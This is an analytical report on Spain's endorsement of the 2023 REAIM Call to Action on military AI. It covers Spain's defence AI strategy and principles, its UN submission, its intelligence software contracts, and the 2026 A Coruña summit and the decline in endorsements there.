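# Spain's endorsement of the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

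## The 2023 Call to Action and what endorsing it committed Spain to

In February 2023 Spain endorsed the Call to Action, a 25-paragraph text on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Call came out of the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February. A state endorses such a text by having its name added to a list, which commits it politically but not legally. Spain hosted a later REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026.

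Military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a further human decision. The Spanish government's *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar* (2025), a submission to the United Nations, lists logistics, training, intelligence, surveillance and target acquisition among the activities that AI is already affecting. Armies also use decision support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to a human commander. Some of these uses come very close to the use of force. According to Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, Ukraine was using a mobile application at the time of the summit that drew on satellite imagery to help front-line troops fire at Russian targets. Because a human still fires, a rule that applies only to autonomous weapons might not cover such a tool.

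### The summit in The Hague

Before 2023, governments discussed military AI mainly in an expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts specific types of weapon. Those talks produced 11 non-binding principles in 2019 but little movement towards a ban, according to Just Security's March 2023 analysis, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

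The Netherlands set up REAIM as a separate discussion from the existing one on autonomous weapons. When it invited proposals for the summit, the Dutch government (2022) noted that concerns about such weapons belonged in "the appropriate fora", and that REAIM would take up the broader topic of military applications. There was also a domestic reason for the summit, which Dutch officials described in an internal note as carrying out a parliamentary motion of April 2019. Ministers had chosen AI for this purpose, according to the note, because of its influence and its many military uses. The Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023* gives the main public aim of the summit as moving the subject higher on the political agenda.

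The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the event and South Korea co-hosted it. The Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the official announcement of the outcome, reports about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Most of them came for about 25 public panels. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, held a closed meeting. The organisers had not invited Russia, and Ukraine did not attend.

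Apart from the Call, the Dutch hosts announced a Global Commission of experts to study how to govern military AI. South Korea offered to hold a second summit, and the United States presented its own Political Declaration, with more specific guidelines. Later REAIM summits each ended in a non-binding text, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña in 2026. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *España acogerá una cumbre internacional* describes REAIM as the main international process for exchanging ideas on military AI among governments, industry, academia and civil society.

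### What the 25 paragraphs ask for

The Dutch government's *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) covers many topics in four pages. Nearly all of it is written in the first person plural, so Spain became part of the "we" by endorsing it. In most of the text, the endorsers recognise, note, stress or welcome something, so the verbs matter more than the topics in determining what Spain committed to.

Three paragraphs contain a commitment by the endorsing states themselves. The strongest promise in the Call is in paragraph 6, where they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. This commits them only to try, so a state that tried and failed would still have kept the promise. (Courthouse News overstated the pledge by reporting that it called on countries "to ensure" human responsibility.) Paragraph 6 also doesn't require a human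 to make every decision. On a literal reading, a state could let software choose a target as long as an officer answered for the result.

Paragraph 11 contains a softer undertaking, in which the endorsers "strive to continue to engage" with those who develop, deploy and use AI in the military domain. Paragraph 17, the only one that uses the word "committed", commits them to continuing an inclusive global dialogue on the subject with participants from outside government. A state can largely keep that commitment by attending the discussions.

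Paragraph 18 invites states to build knowledge through research, training courses and capacity-building, and encourages them to exchange good practices and lessons learnt. Paragraph 19 invites them to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. Spain issues these invitations as an endorser and also receives them as a state. A government that declined would break no promise, but it would be in the odd position of urging others to write a strategy that it had not written itself.

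Some paragraphs are harder to classify. "We promote" the exchange of good practices (paragraph 14) and "we support" further research by universities and think tanks (paragraph 21) sound like actions but set no task. Others contain a standard but don't specify who must meet it. Under paragraph 10, data for AI systems should be handled in line with international law, with controls on data quality from the early design phase. Under paragraph 13, military personnel who use AI should sufficiently understand its limitations, including possible biases in the data.

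In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This can be read as a warning that a hurried or overloaded operator is a poor safeguard, so states have to design their oversight accordingly, or as permission for less oversight wherever machines work faster than people. Nothing else in the text settles which reading is right, and neither did the speakers in The Hague. Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, told the summit that the human always has to make the decision, and then added that "there are exceptions", as Courthouse News reported.

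The remaining paragraphs mostly acknowledge general points or appeal to companies and researchers, and they give governments nothing to do. The text Spain endorsed is also in part a case for using military AI. In paragraph 8, the endorsers accept that adopting AI prematurely, without enough testing, may cause harm, but also that a state that adopts it too late may suffer a military disadvantage.

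That leaves five points on which one could later hold Spain to the Call.

| Paragraph | Form | What Spain would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Undertaking | Work on rules or procedures that keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions involving military AI |
| 11 | Undertaking to "strive" | Continued contact with those who develop, deploy and use military AI |
| 17 | Commitment | A continuing part in the global dialogue, with participants from outside government |
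| 18 | Invitation | Research, training, and an exchange of good practices with other states |
| 19 | Invitation | A national framework, strategy or set of principles on responsible military AI |

### What endorsement means in law

The Call fits the Spanish legal category of *acuerdo internacional no normativo* (non-normative international agreement), although no known Spanish document formally classes it that way. This category covers declarations of intent and political commitments that do not create international obligations. It is separate from treaties, which Article 2 of Law 25/2014, the law on treaties, defines as written agreements governed by international law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2014).

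Spain also has different procedures for the two kinds of agreement. The Council of Ministers must authorise the signing of a treaty, and the government then refers the treaty to parliament for approval or for information. A non-normative agreement only has to be reported to the Council of Ministers, and only if it is important enough.

In its 2025 submission to the United Nations, the Spanish government cites its *adhesión* to the Call. The word can mislead because in Law 25/2014 it is a technical term for the act by which Spain consents to be bound by a multilateral treaty that it has not previously signed or ratified. The Call is not a treaty, so here the word can only have its everyday sense of joining. In the same submission, Spain states that it "asume y hace suyos los principios" of the Call, meaning that it takes on the principles as its own. This adds no legal obligation, but it is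 politically firmer than most of the Call. Because Spain also wrote it on its own behalf, it strengthens the case for measuring Spain against the whole text.

It is hard to show whether a state has kept or broken the Call, because the text sets no deadlines, requires no reports and gives nobody the job of verifying what states do. It also does not define AI, responsible use or human oversight; the Dutch government left it to the future Global Commission to clarify how to define AI in the military domain. The Call neither bans nor limits any weapon, and it does not mention legal reviews, in which a state checks before use that a new weapon is lawful. Spain's existing duties under the law of armed conflict apply with or without the Call. Just Security called the text "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures", but considered it politically significant because it committed a large group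 of states to keeping the issue on the international agenda.

### Who endorsed it, and Spain's part in the summit

The Dutch government's official list of endorsers has 57 names. It includes Spain, as well as the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom, which are all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except Russia. Endorsement was normal for a European government, since 24 of the 27 European Union member states endorsed, all but Austria, Hungary and Ireland. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse.

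The number announced on the day was higher. Hoekstra (2023), the Dutch foreign minister and host, said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, "More than 60 countries have already endorsed the Call to Action". Reporters repeated the figure, and in 2024 Lee still wrote of "around 60 nations" in a Reuters story, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*. The Dutch government does not seem to have explained the difference. Most likely, Hoekstra gave a provisional count, perhaps including governments that had voiced support without confirming it. Just Security was already reporting 57 a month later, and there is no sign that any state withdrew. Dutch officials soon switched to "more than 50", the figure used in the internal note on the summit's results and by Brekelmans (2026), the Dutch defence minister, in his speech *Toespraak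 minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*.

No Spanish statement from the summit is known, and no public document names a Spanish delegate. The Dutch had invited every EU foreign minister, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but Spain's minister, José Manuel Albares, was in Addis Ababa for African Union meetings from 14 to 16 February. The travel lists in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Informe anual de Acción Exterior 2023* include no trip to The Hague that month by him or any of his secretaries of state. Someone from the defence ministry or the embassy may well have represented Spain.

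In the same annual report, the ministry did not mention REAIM in its pages on disarmament and technology diplomacy. Those pages did include the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Spain signed in November 2023. This is weak evidence of what Spanish officials thought of the Call, but it suggests the ministry did not count the endorsement among the year's achievements.

### The criticism and the organisers' reply

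Critics objected at once, mostly to what the Call left out. A Reuters report, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, cited human rights experts and academics. They pointed out that the Call was not legally binding and said it failed to address AI-guided drones, weapons that could kill with no human intervention, and the danger of AI escalating a conflict. The criticism about escalation was a little unfair, since the preamble lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns, though no paragraph commits anyone to do anything about it. The critics were right about autonomous weapons, a term that appears nowhere in the Call.

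Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Courthouse News that the pledge lacked any enforcement mechanism and added language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". If she is right, the Call did some harm, because governments could point to it instead of negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the commitments weak. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding ban on such weapons, which Human Rights Watch described as a stark contrast to the Dutch and American initiatives. ECNL, a European civil society organisation, and eight other groups asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on developing military AI systems in their *Open letter* (2023).

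The organisers presented the Call as a first step. Hoekstra described the summit as "only the starting point of a long process", and argued that governing AI had more to do with managing risk than with traditional arms control. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government called the text an important first step towards bringing in as many countries as possible, and the internal note describes it as a first step towards international agreements. On this view, a broad text had to come before rules, because rules that few governments accept would not bind those that matter most. Some of the experts in The Hague also doubted that a treaty was the right tool. Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, said it was hard to update treaties as fast as the field moves, and to regulate technology with both civilian and military uses.

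The list of endorsers supports much of the organisers' case. The United States and China accepted the same text on military AI, and it is hard to believe they would have accepted binding limits that week. But Brazil, South Africa and Austria, which all favoured a ban on autonomous weapons, did not endorse even this modest text.

Dorsey's charge is harder to assess from the events of 2023 because it concerns what governments would do afterwards. But the Call did not make states choose between endorsing it and supporting a binding treaty elsewhere, so Spain was free to do both. Chile endorsed the Call after joining Brazil and Mexico in 2021 in proposing elements of a future framework on autonomous weapons.

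## What Spain did between the first summit and its own, 2023 to 2025

The Call invites states to develop national strategies and principles for responsible military AI, and Spain had both by the end of 2023. That year the Secretariat of State for Defence, part of the defence ministry, approved Resolution 11197/2023, a strategy for developing, introducing and using AI across the ministry. The ministry does not seem to have published the text. Outsiders know it mainly from a summary in Spain's April 2025 submission to the United Nations and from remarks by the head of CESTIC, the ministry's centre for information and communication systems.

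### The 2023 defence AI strategy

The strategy's four pillars are data management, AI infrastructure, research and innovation, and the training, recruitment and retention of staff. The ministry wants to use AI in operations, intelligence, logistics and cybersecurity, and to support decision-making. It also adopted seven principles, which Spain set out for the UN.

| Principle | What it requires in practice |
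|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Build and use every system so that people can clearly supervise it and answer for the result |
| Intelligibility and traceability | Make systems understandable to the staff concerned, with methods, sources and procedures that an auditor can check |
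| Reliability and transparency | Keep each system to explicit, well-defined uses, test it within those uses throughout its life, and give interested parties a general understanding of it |
| Governability | Use systems as their designers intended, detect unintended consequences, and have a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly |
| Bias mitigation | Take all necessary measures to minimise errors and subjective leanings |
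| Privacy | Respect people's privacy from the design stage onwards |

Governability is the most concrete of the seven. It requires the ministry to know what a system is supposed to do, watch for departures from that, and be able to stop it. The ministry could not properly buy a drone or a planning tool from a supplier that allowed none of this. Under the rule about well-defined uses, it also could not simply take a program it had tested for sorting satellite images and start using it to propose targets.

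Other principles leave far more room for interpretation. "All necessary measures" against bias means little until someone decides which measures are necessary. Spain's summary does not name an office that makes such decisions or one that can keep a system out of service.

### Whether the strategy came from the Call

The strategy and the Call both date from 2023, but it is unclear whether Spain wrote the strategy in response to the Call. No public source seems to give the day on which the ministry approved it. The resolution's high number suggests a date after February, but only if the ministry numbers its resolutions in order from January. Even a later date would not show that the strategy was a response, because a strategy for a whole ministry takes a long time to write and officials may well have started before the summit.

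The content of Spain's principles suggests that they draw on NATO's. Spain told the UN that its principles are in line with the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, which NATO revised in 2024. NATO's principles are lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Spain lists the same six in the same order, under slightly longer names, and adds privacy at the end. NATO published its strategy in October 2021 (Pareja Pérez, *Usos, retos y oportunidades de la inteligencia artificial en el Ejército*), sixteen months before the summit in The Hague.

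By then the ministry had also studied the ethics of military AI itself. In the lecture *Conferencia inaugural*, Millán Martínez (2025), the lieutenant general who heads CESTIC, says the strategy took into account an ethical study led by the ministry's centre for national defence studies. The same centre published a book on the military uses of AI, automation and robotics in 2021. According to Pareja Pérez, a colonel in the army's training and doctrine command, the command carried out two studies of AI that year with the University of Granada and the defence engineering company Isdefe. In May 2022 the army devoted its annual conference on future challenges to the ethical and legal side of decisions in the digital age.

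Senior officers kept writing about AI after the summit. The Chief of Defence Staff issued a vision paper in March 2024, and a month later the head of CESTIC set out his own view in the Revista Española de Defensa (2024), the ministry's magazine. He argued that armed forces now receive more information than people can handle, and that AI will keep commanders and their staffs from being overwhelmed and will speed up their decisions. He wanted this done under "rigorous ethical control", with a single governance system to guarantee good data and protect it from adversaries.

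Paragraph 12 of the Call raises the same human limits in connection with oversight, while the head of CESTIC sees them as a reason to adopt AI. The two positions are compatible, but the faster software produces options, the less time an officer may have to check them. The article does not address this difficulty.

He mentioned neither the Call nor the strategy in that article. In his lecture, Millán Martínez cited the Bletchley Declaration and several other initiatives on the ethics of AI, but not the Call. These omissions fit the rest of the evidence but are weak evidence themselves, because the article is only two pages long and the lecture is mostly about moral philosophy.

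Spain can therefore claim to have what paragraph 19 invites states to develop, because the invitation does not depend on when or why a state wrote its strategy. The seven principles did not come from the Call. The Call may have hastened the strategy's approval or influenced some of its wording, but only the full text or the drafting papers could show whether it did.

### What Spain told the United Nations in April 2025

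In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. Spain's five-page reply is the fullest public account of its policy in these years. In it, Spain cited its endorsement of the Blueprint for Action, the Seoul text, and adopted the principles of both the Blueprint and the Call. It also mentioned other international commitments without naming them, most likely meaning the Political Declaration that the United States had presented in The Hague.

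The Blueprint goes further than the Call on weapons of mass destruction. It stresses human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the need to stop AI from helping states or terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. Spain has no nuclear weapons, so the first point has little bearing on its own forces. The Blueprint also says that responsibility and accountability can never pass to a machine, which is more relevant to Spain.

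In its submission, Spain went further and said that it does not delegate the final decision to machines. That sentence, at least, rules out the looser reading of paragraph 6 of the Call.

The wording changes elsewhere in the same document. In one passage Spain promises only not to delegate *responsibility* to machines, which the Call and the Blueprint already require. In another it promises not to leave critical decisions "exclusively" to AI, which could allow a machine to share in them. Spain also says it is still working to ensure effective human control over critical decisions in military operations. This may be loose drafting, and the strictest sentence may be the real policy. But Spain does not define a "final" or a "critical" decision. If a program picks out a vehicle, ranks it first among the possible targets and gives an officer ten seconds to approve the strike, the officer has formally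 made the final decision, but it is hard to tell from this text whether that is enough.

Spain is more precise about testing. It plans to test each AI system in an environment different from the one in which developers trained it, because a system can do well on data that resemble its training data and then fail on other data. Testers would also put the system under heavy load and in changing scenarios to see how far its behaviour departs from what the ministry allows. Spain lists the dangers as biased data, badly trained models whose errors could be catastrophic in operations, cyberattacks, and data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data to make the system fail. Its remedies include regular audits, plans for recovering from a failure, and a record of what people did alongside the AI.

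Much of this is in the future tense. Spain does not name any system that has gone through these tests, give any figures, or mention legal reviews of new weapons. Leaving out legal reviews does not breach the Call, but a state would use such a review to apply its promise of lawful use to a particular weapon.

The submission has firmer evidence on training and the exchange of good practices, which paragraph 18 of the Call encourages. The Spanish staff college was working with its British, French, German and Italian counterparts to set up a joint area on AI in military education. Spanish officials took part in NATO's Data and AI Review Board and passed on its advice within the ministry, including a toolkit for assessing whether a system follows NATO's principles. The ministry also published research, such as the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos' collective volume *La inteligencia artificial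 en la geopolítica y los conflictos* (2024). The partners named in the submission are all allies, whereas paragraph 17 of the Call concerns a global dialogue. Spain's main contribution to that dialogue was its offer to host the next REAIM summit, which it still expected to hold in 2025.

Spain acknowledged that three pieces of work were unfinished. Officials were still drafting a set of rules and good practices for military AI, writing a guide to good practice that "could be" the basis of a document for the whole ministry, and working towards having recognised bodies certify AI systems. Pareja Pérez had listed some kind of accreditation authority among the open questions about three years earlier, in an article apparently written in 2022.

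As of April 2025, the ministry had principles but was still writing the rules for how officers and purchasing officials should apply them. Drafting such rules is the kind of work promised in paragraph 6 of the Call, so Spain was keeping to its wording.

### Autonomous weapons

Spain did not discuss autonomous weapons in the submission, apart from a general promise to keep the autonomy of systems under human control. It had already taken a position on them before the Call, in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Pareja Pérez, Spain wanted to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and saw no reason to treat other autonomous weapons as unlawful by definition. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel preferred to discuss how states use such weapons rather than their technical features.

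Spain's defence ministry supported weapons with some autonomy, including lethal ones, provided that a human operator took part in the process or controlled it. It considered automation indispensable because forces under attack have little time to react. Spain also held that too much human control could make a system less effective.

The 2023 strategy seems to have turned part of this into national policy. Millán Martínez told his audience that he had deliberately left out lethal autonomous systems because the strategy explicitly excludes them from the Spanish arsenal. The Call did not require this exclusion, and its scope depends on how the strategy defines such systems. Pareja Pérez wrote that the army did not contemplate using "completely autonomous" lethal weapons, meaning those with no human intervention. If the strategy uses the same definition, it excludes only those weapons.

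AI can still do a great deal in an attack under such a rule. In the same lecture, the head of CESTIC said that AI is especially efficient in targeting. Pareja Pérez went further and suggested that part of target acquisition could become autonomous, to avoid "the delays produced by human intervention". An army could do that and still leave the last step to a person, but it would lose time in which a person might notice a mistake.

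Millán Martínez considered the workings and results of autonomous AI unpredictable for now, which makes it hard to guarantee that such systems follow the law of armed conflict. In its submission to the UN, Spain had insisted that military AI must be reliable and predictable. Together, the two statements imply that Spain should not yet use AI with much autonomy in combat, although that conclusion appears in neither.

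### What the armed forces bought

Public contracts give some idea of the work that the principles would have to govern. In August 2023 the army hired a Spanish remote-sensing company for €17,950 to help with an AI project on operational military planning, according to a notice in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023). The army received three bids and scored them on experience with similar AI projects (40 per cent), training in AI (20 per cent) and price (40 per cent). The contract was small, but operational planning is close to the decisions that the Call is about.

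Two months later, on 10 October 2023, the defence staff awarded Palantir, an American data-analysis company, a much larger contract, worth €16.54 million, for software to combine and analyse military intelligence. The Boletín Oficial del Estado (November 2023) shows that the staff negotiated without a public call for bids and received one offer. The purchase followed a trial that the staff had contracted before the Call existed (Boletín Oficial del Estado, December 2022).

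The gazette does not describe Palantir's software as AI. It could still be counted as AI because Pareja Pérez calls data fusion, the merging of information from many sources into one picture, the first and most widespread military application of AI. In a written answer to parliament, the government said the contract was meant to support analysis and "operational" decision-making (Gobierno de España, *Respuesta del Gobierno*, 2026). That puts the software close to a decision support system, though the government did not say whether it recommends actions or only organises information.

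Most of what is public about the trial comes from a dispute over access to documents. In July 2023 an applicant asked the ministry which other companies it had considered, which experts it had consulted and what the trial had involved. The ministry answered in part. The Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2024) reproduces the ministry's account of a four-month trial in which intelligence analysts, ministry technicians and Palantir engineers tested a product called Gotham. They assessed how well it merged and searched different kinds of data and displayed links between items over time and on a map. They also examined its access controls and whether it could keep an audit trail of every user and administrator, which would help with traceability.

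CESTIC had to report on the main contract before it could go ahead, and raised no objection. Its report covered whether the purchase fitted the ministry's information technology policy, met a need already in the ministry's plans and belonged in its planned systems. None of these criteria tested the purchase against the seven principles. The ministry may have done that separately, but it did not mention doing so.

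The ministry withheld the rest, citing official secrecy, national security and commercial confidentiality. The applicant complained to the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, the independent body that oversees access to public information, which rejected her complaint in February 2024. The council doubted that the secrecy rules for arms purchases covered everything about a software company's qualifications, but it accepted that revealing what only Palantir could offer would harm both national defence and the company. The refusal shows how little an outsider can expect from the promise in the ministry's strategy to give interested parties a general understanding of its AI.

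The defence staff kept adding to the same intelligence system. In November 2025 the Boletín Oficial del Estado announced a contract for a "predictive intelligence" platform to monitor maritime areas. Software that predicts ships' behaviour would normally count as AI, though the contract's title does not use the term.

Critics have concentrated on Palantir. Alejandro Pozo, a researcher on armed conflicts, complained to the Catalan newspaper Ara that the government cites national security to avoid publishing much of the information, and he suspected there may be other, unpublicized contracts. In April 2026 two members of the lower house from the left-wing alliance Sumar submitted a written question to the government. They called Palantir's tools opaque and asked what criteria and democratic controls the ministry had applied in choosing them.

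The Gobierno de España replied on 10 June 2026 that the servers are on ministry premises, the company has no direct or remote access to the data, and no subcontractor is involved. It also said the ministry does not use the software for mass surveillance, profiling individuals or collecting data from social media. These privacy assurances are specific, but nobody outside the ministry can easily check them. The government referred in general terms to legal controls when it addressed oversight. On the matter in paragraph 6 of the Call, it did not explain how an analyst or commander verifies the software's output before acting on it, or who answers for the decision if the software was wrong.

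## The A Coruña summit of February 2026 and who endorsed its text

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. This is the easiest of Spain's actions to connect with the Call, because paragraph 17 includes a commitment to a continuing global dialogue. But fewer states endorsed the summit's text, the Pathways to Action, than had endorsed the text of either earlier summit, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

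### How the summit came to A Coruña

Spain had offered to host the summit by April 2025, when it mentioned the plan to the United Nations. The government does not seem to have explained publicly why it volunteered or whether any other country wanted to host. *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) names the foreign and defence ministries and A Coruña's city council as the organisers, working with the Dutch and South Korean governments.

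The choice of A Coruña probably had to do with the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), which is based there and through which the digital ministry supported the summit, though no official statement confirms this. AESIA's presence added no oversight of the armed forces, because the EU's AI Act, which the agency helps enforce, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

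Spain had first planned the summit for the second half of 2025, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. RSIS calls the delay "inadvertent" but gives no cause, and no Spanish explanation is known. The foreign ministry announced the new dates on 4 December 2025, writing that foreign and defence ministers "will be invited" and giving outside groups ten days to propose activities. Two months' public notice was short for a meeting of this size, though diplomats may well have known the dates earlier.

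Spain wanted the third summit to focus on applying the principles produced at the earlier ones. In *Summit 2026*, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for "concrete, practical, and realistic steps" to turn what states had already agreed into tangible measures, and for closer cooperation among experts from different regions and fields.

### The two days

*Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), published in the defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, reports that more than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations took part. *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 1,500 registered participants and more than 80 delegations. The two participant figures are compatible if some of those registered did not attend. By either count, the summit was smaller than the one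 in The Hague, which drew about 2,000 people.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2026 Program* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dated three days before the opening, shows a broader agenda than the Call's. The first plenary was on artificial general intelligence, AI agents and human control. Two consecutive sessions covered the elements of autonomous weapons, a term the Call does not use. Others covered decision support systems, cyber operations, predictive maintenance, staff training, the Global Commission's report and red lines for AI in nuclear command. Jessica Dorsey, who had criticised the Call in 2023, was listed as a speaker on respect for international law.

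Companies demonstrated their products in an exhibition throughout the summit. Navantia, the state-owned shipbuilder, presented a digital system for ships that it had developed with the University of Vigo. The Call's endorsers had said in paragraph 11 that they would strive for this kind of contact with developers.

Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the Chief of the Defence Staff, gave the most substantial of the published Spanish speeches. He described a battlefield with so many sensors that an enemy can find, track and hit any platform near the front, and said staffs must merge data from six domains almost in real time. He considered AI a necessity in such a war and thought it could partly make up for shortages of equipment and personnel. He also wanted Spain and its allies to develop their own systems and depend less on outsiders, though his staff had bought Palantir's software a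 little over two years earlier.

López Calderón said that NATO's principles were mandatory requirements for any AI system in the alliance, and that "human in the loop" was a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for the Spanish forces. The phrase usually means that a system cannot act until a person approves. But he used it for the idea that people always remain ultimately accountable for what an AI system does, which is no stricter than paragraph 6 of the Call. He may have intended the usual meaning.

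Three senior officers from the army, navy and air force were more practical. They agreed that AI should support decisions and that nobody should treat its suggestions as binding orders. CESTIC head Millán Martínez, who chaired their discussion, had said at the summit that AI does not replace human judgement but does "amplify its consequences".

A storm disrupted the ceremonies. Margarita Robles, the defence minister, missed the opening because her plane had to land in Santiago de Compostela, The Diplomat in Spain reported in *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* (2026). The secretary of state for defence, Amparo Valcarce, missed it too, so a general read out her speech, in which she argued that the summit should be about application as well as reflection. The next day the foreign minister, Albares, and the digital minister, Óscar López, had to turn back to Madrid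 on their way to the closing session. Alberto Ucelay, a senior foreign ministry official, took Albares's place and asked for a permanent dialogue between REAIM and the United Nations, and for the summit's conclusions to feed into existing UN debates.

Robles reached the venue later on the first day and told journalists that AI was essential in any military scenario but that in difficult times "the ethical component is very important". (The English edition of the defence ministry's magazine translates this as "paramount", which is stronger than the *muy importante* in Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026).) She also met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, Mauritania and North Macedonia. Of these, only Kenya is on the list of endorsers.

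### Who endorsed the text

On 5 February, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later. The undated official list, in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*, has 45 names. No higher total is known as of early December 2026.

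| Summit | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 5 February 2026 | 35 | No | No |
| A Coruña, 26 February 2026 | 40 | No | No |
| A Coruña, undated official list | 45 | No | No |

Early comparisons overstated the fall in endorsements. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn compared the 35 states that endorsed the text on the first day with about 60 at each earlier summit. Their article appeared a week after the summit, before ten more states joined. On the official lists, the total fell by about a fifth, from 57 in 2023 to 45. Compared with Seoul, it fell by about a quarter.

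The share of participants that endorsed is less certain, because the foreign ministry's count of 85 delegations includes international organisations, which suggests that fewer than 85 states were in A Coruña. Of the 85 delegations, a little over half have now endorsed. In The Hague the share was about 70 per cent (57 of 80).

Of the 57 states on the Hague list, 33 are among the 45 that endorsed the A Coruña text and 24 are not. The 24 include the United States, China, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Some of them may not have attended, so a state's absence from the list does not necessarily mean it refused to endorse. Another 12 states, among them Austria, Ireland, Pakistan and Ukraine, endorsed in A Coruña but not in The Hague.

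Support within the European Union hardly fell, from 24 of the 27 members in 2023 to 22. Austria, Hungary and Ireland joined this time, while Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states dropped out. Most of the decline therefore took place outside the EU. India, Brazil and South Africa are again missing from the list. Despite Spain's ties with Latin America, only Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed the text from that region.

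### Why the number fell

Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to endorse any joint text. Horowitz and Kahn, two American researchers whom the organisers had listed as speakers, similarly argued that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to endorse principles it might oppose. RSIS also cited recent fears that the United States might annex Greenland.

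This could explain why Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, did not endorse the text. But Reuters did not name the hesitant countries, and no Polish or Baltic official seems to have given this reason in public. Denmark, to which Greenland belongs, endorsed the text, as did 23 other NATO members. Tension with Washington may have kept a few European states from endorsing, but it is a less obvious reason for states in other regions not to endorse.

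Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Their discomfort was more likely with the specific measures, which a government might later have to explain not taking. They had little reason to object to the document's general attitude to military AI, since the text that REAIM (2026) published opens with the benefits, such as keeping personnel out of danger and protecting civilians better.

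More concrete wording may also have attracted some states. Austria may have endorsed the A Coruña text because it had found the vaguer Call too weak, though it may have had other reasons.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, blamed governments' reluctance to endorse the text on a "prisoner's dilemma". Every government might be safer if all of them accepted limits on military AI, but each fears falling behind adversaries that do not. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast. His argument is weaker for a text that is not legally binding, because a state that endorsed it could still change course. Ukraine endorsed the text despite having more reason than any other endorser to fear a military disadvantage.

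RSIS attributed part of the fall to the delay, during which states seemed to lose some momentum on military AI. It rejected the suggestion that the UN General Assembly's discussions, which began in 2024, had drawn states away from REAIM, noting that the Netherlands and South Korea had themselves sponsored the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries. Other governments could still have decided that one forum was enough, whatever the sponsors intended.

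### China and the United States

China had long preferred to work through the UN. At the Hague summit it had recommended doing so, the South China Morning Post reported, although it also endorsed the Call. It did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul.

Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation to A Coruña. According to the ministry's account, which appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he said weapons should always remain under human control and urged states to stop pursuing absolute military advantage. He also wanted the UN to play its due role, with rules based on broad consensus. He said China would develop military AI according to its security needs but would not enter an arms race.

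Much of this is close to what Spain said at the summit, and Li's account does not explain why China refused the text. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because it considered terms such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the framework would lock in Western technological dominance, and needed room to develop its own systems. He also objected that the declaration had no practical binding force and that it might constrain China, two complaints that are hard to reconcile. His article shows how a Chinese newspaper presented the decision, but it is not a government statement.

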